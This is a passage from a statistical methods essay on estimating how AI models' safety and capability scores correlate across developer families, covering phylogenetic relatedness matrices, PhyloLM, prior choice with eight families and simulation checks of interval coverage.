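with the same matrix K for safety. Phylogenetic regression does this for species and languages, taking K from a family tree. In *Computational Typology*, relatedness fades with the distance t between two languages along the tree, as e^(−λt). If λ = 0.5, languages at a distance of 1 have a relatedness of 0.61, and those at a distance of 4 have 0.14. Spanish can then be closer to Portuguese than to Greek, although all three belong to the same family.

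For prefixes and prepositions, adding the tree improved the log Bayes factor by a further 27. The estimated correlation within families became 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62, whereas even its sign was uncertain when the model used only family labels. The new estimate isn't quite the same quantity as the old one, because it describes how the two features change together along the branches of the tree. A panel of 26 models has far fewer branches from which to estimate this correlation.

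Jäger's language tree is based on the words for 105 basic concepts, not on the grammatical features under study. AI researchers likewise need to establish how models are related using data other than the safety scores they are studying. In *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), models from the same family tended to have similar results across safety tasks, but a relatedness matrix built from those results would be circular. Two unrelated models with similar safety scores would look like relatives, and their similarity would then be attributed to shared ancestry.

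PhyloLM, which adapts genetic distance to language models, is a more promising source of K. It compares the text that models produce from the same short prompts, so it doesn't need safety scores or developers' records. However, unrelated models can produce similar text because they are similarly capable or learned from the same public data. Using PhyloLM distances as K could then remove part of the relation between safety and capability that researchers want to measure.

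Analysts who fill in the similarity matrix K by hand also have to keep its values consistent with each other. If models A and B are unrelated, a model made by merging them cannot have a relatedness of 0.9 to both, because some combination of the three scores would then have a negative variance. If A and B contribute equally, the merged model's relatedness to each can be at most √0.5 ≈ 0.71. With a few dozen models, it is safest to use a similarity matrix to check the result from family labels.

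### Eight families and the choice of prior

The correlation between families is the hardest parameter to estimate, because each family contributes only one pair of averages. Suppose these averages are known exactly and correlate at 0.6. The table compares the uniform prior with a skeptical prior that has 95% of its weight between −0.58 and +0.58.

| Prior for ρ_between | 8 families | 40 families |
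|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.43 (−0.22 to 0.85) | 0.57 (0.32 to 0.75) |
| Skeptical | 0.24 (−0.26 to 0.66) | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.69) |

The skeptical prior nearly halves the estimate with eight families but makes much less difference with 40, where both intervals exclude zero. The eight developers in the *Safetywashing* panel would give even less information than the table suggests, because each developer's average comes from only one to eight models. Analysts should therefore report the result under at least two priors.

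The third layer also assumes that families are like random draws from one population. But AI developers are a small group of companies that copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and sometimes train on each other's outputs. The equations would predict that a developer missing from the panel has results like those of the others, with the same spread, and nothing in the data could correct that prediction.

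Partial pooling can also give misleading estimates for an unusual developer. If one company puts much more work into safety than the others, partial pooling moves its estimates toward the average, most strongly when it has few models. Including a measure of safety effort would help if one existed, but with eight families the analysis could support at most one such variable.

### Checking the intervals by simulation

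Analysts can test whether the intervals deserve their label before applying the equations to real models. They would:

1. Choose true values, such as ρ_between = 0.6 and ρ_within = 0, and realistic reliabilities, such as 0.96 for capability and 0.70 for safety.
2. Generate 2,000 artificial panels with the real family sizes of 8, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1.
3. Fit the equations to each panel and record whether the 95% interval contains the true correlation.
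4. Repeat with other true values and priors, and run the jackknife on the same panels for comparison.

With 2,000 panels, the estimated coverage has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so 95% coverage is easy to distinguish from 90%. Varying the true values matters because a credible interval has the right coverage on average over its prior, but not necessarily at each value. For example, if the true correlation across eight families were 0.9, the 95% interval from the skeptical prior in the table would miss that value in well over 90% of panels, even with exact family averages.

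The simulation should also break the assumptions on purpose. Some artificial panels could include two developers whose models are far safer than the rest, slopes that differ between families, or a judge whose errors affect both scores. If coverage stays near 95% only when the artificial data follow the equations exactly, the intervals for real models are probably too narrow.
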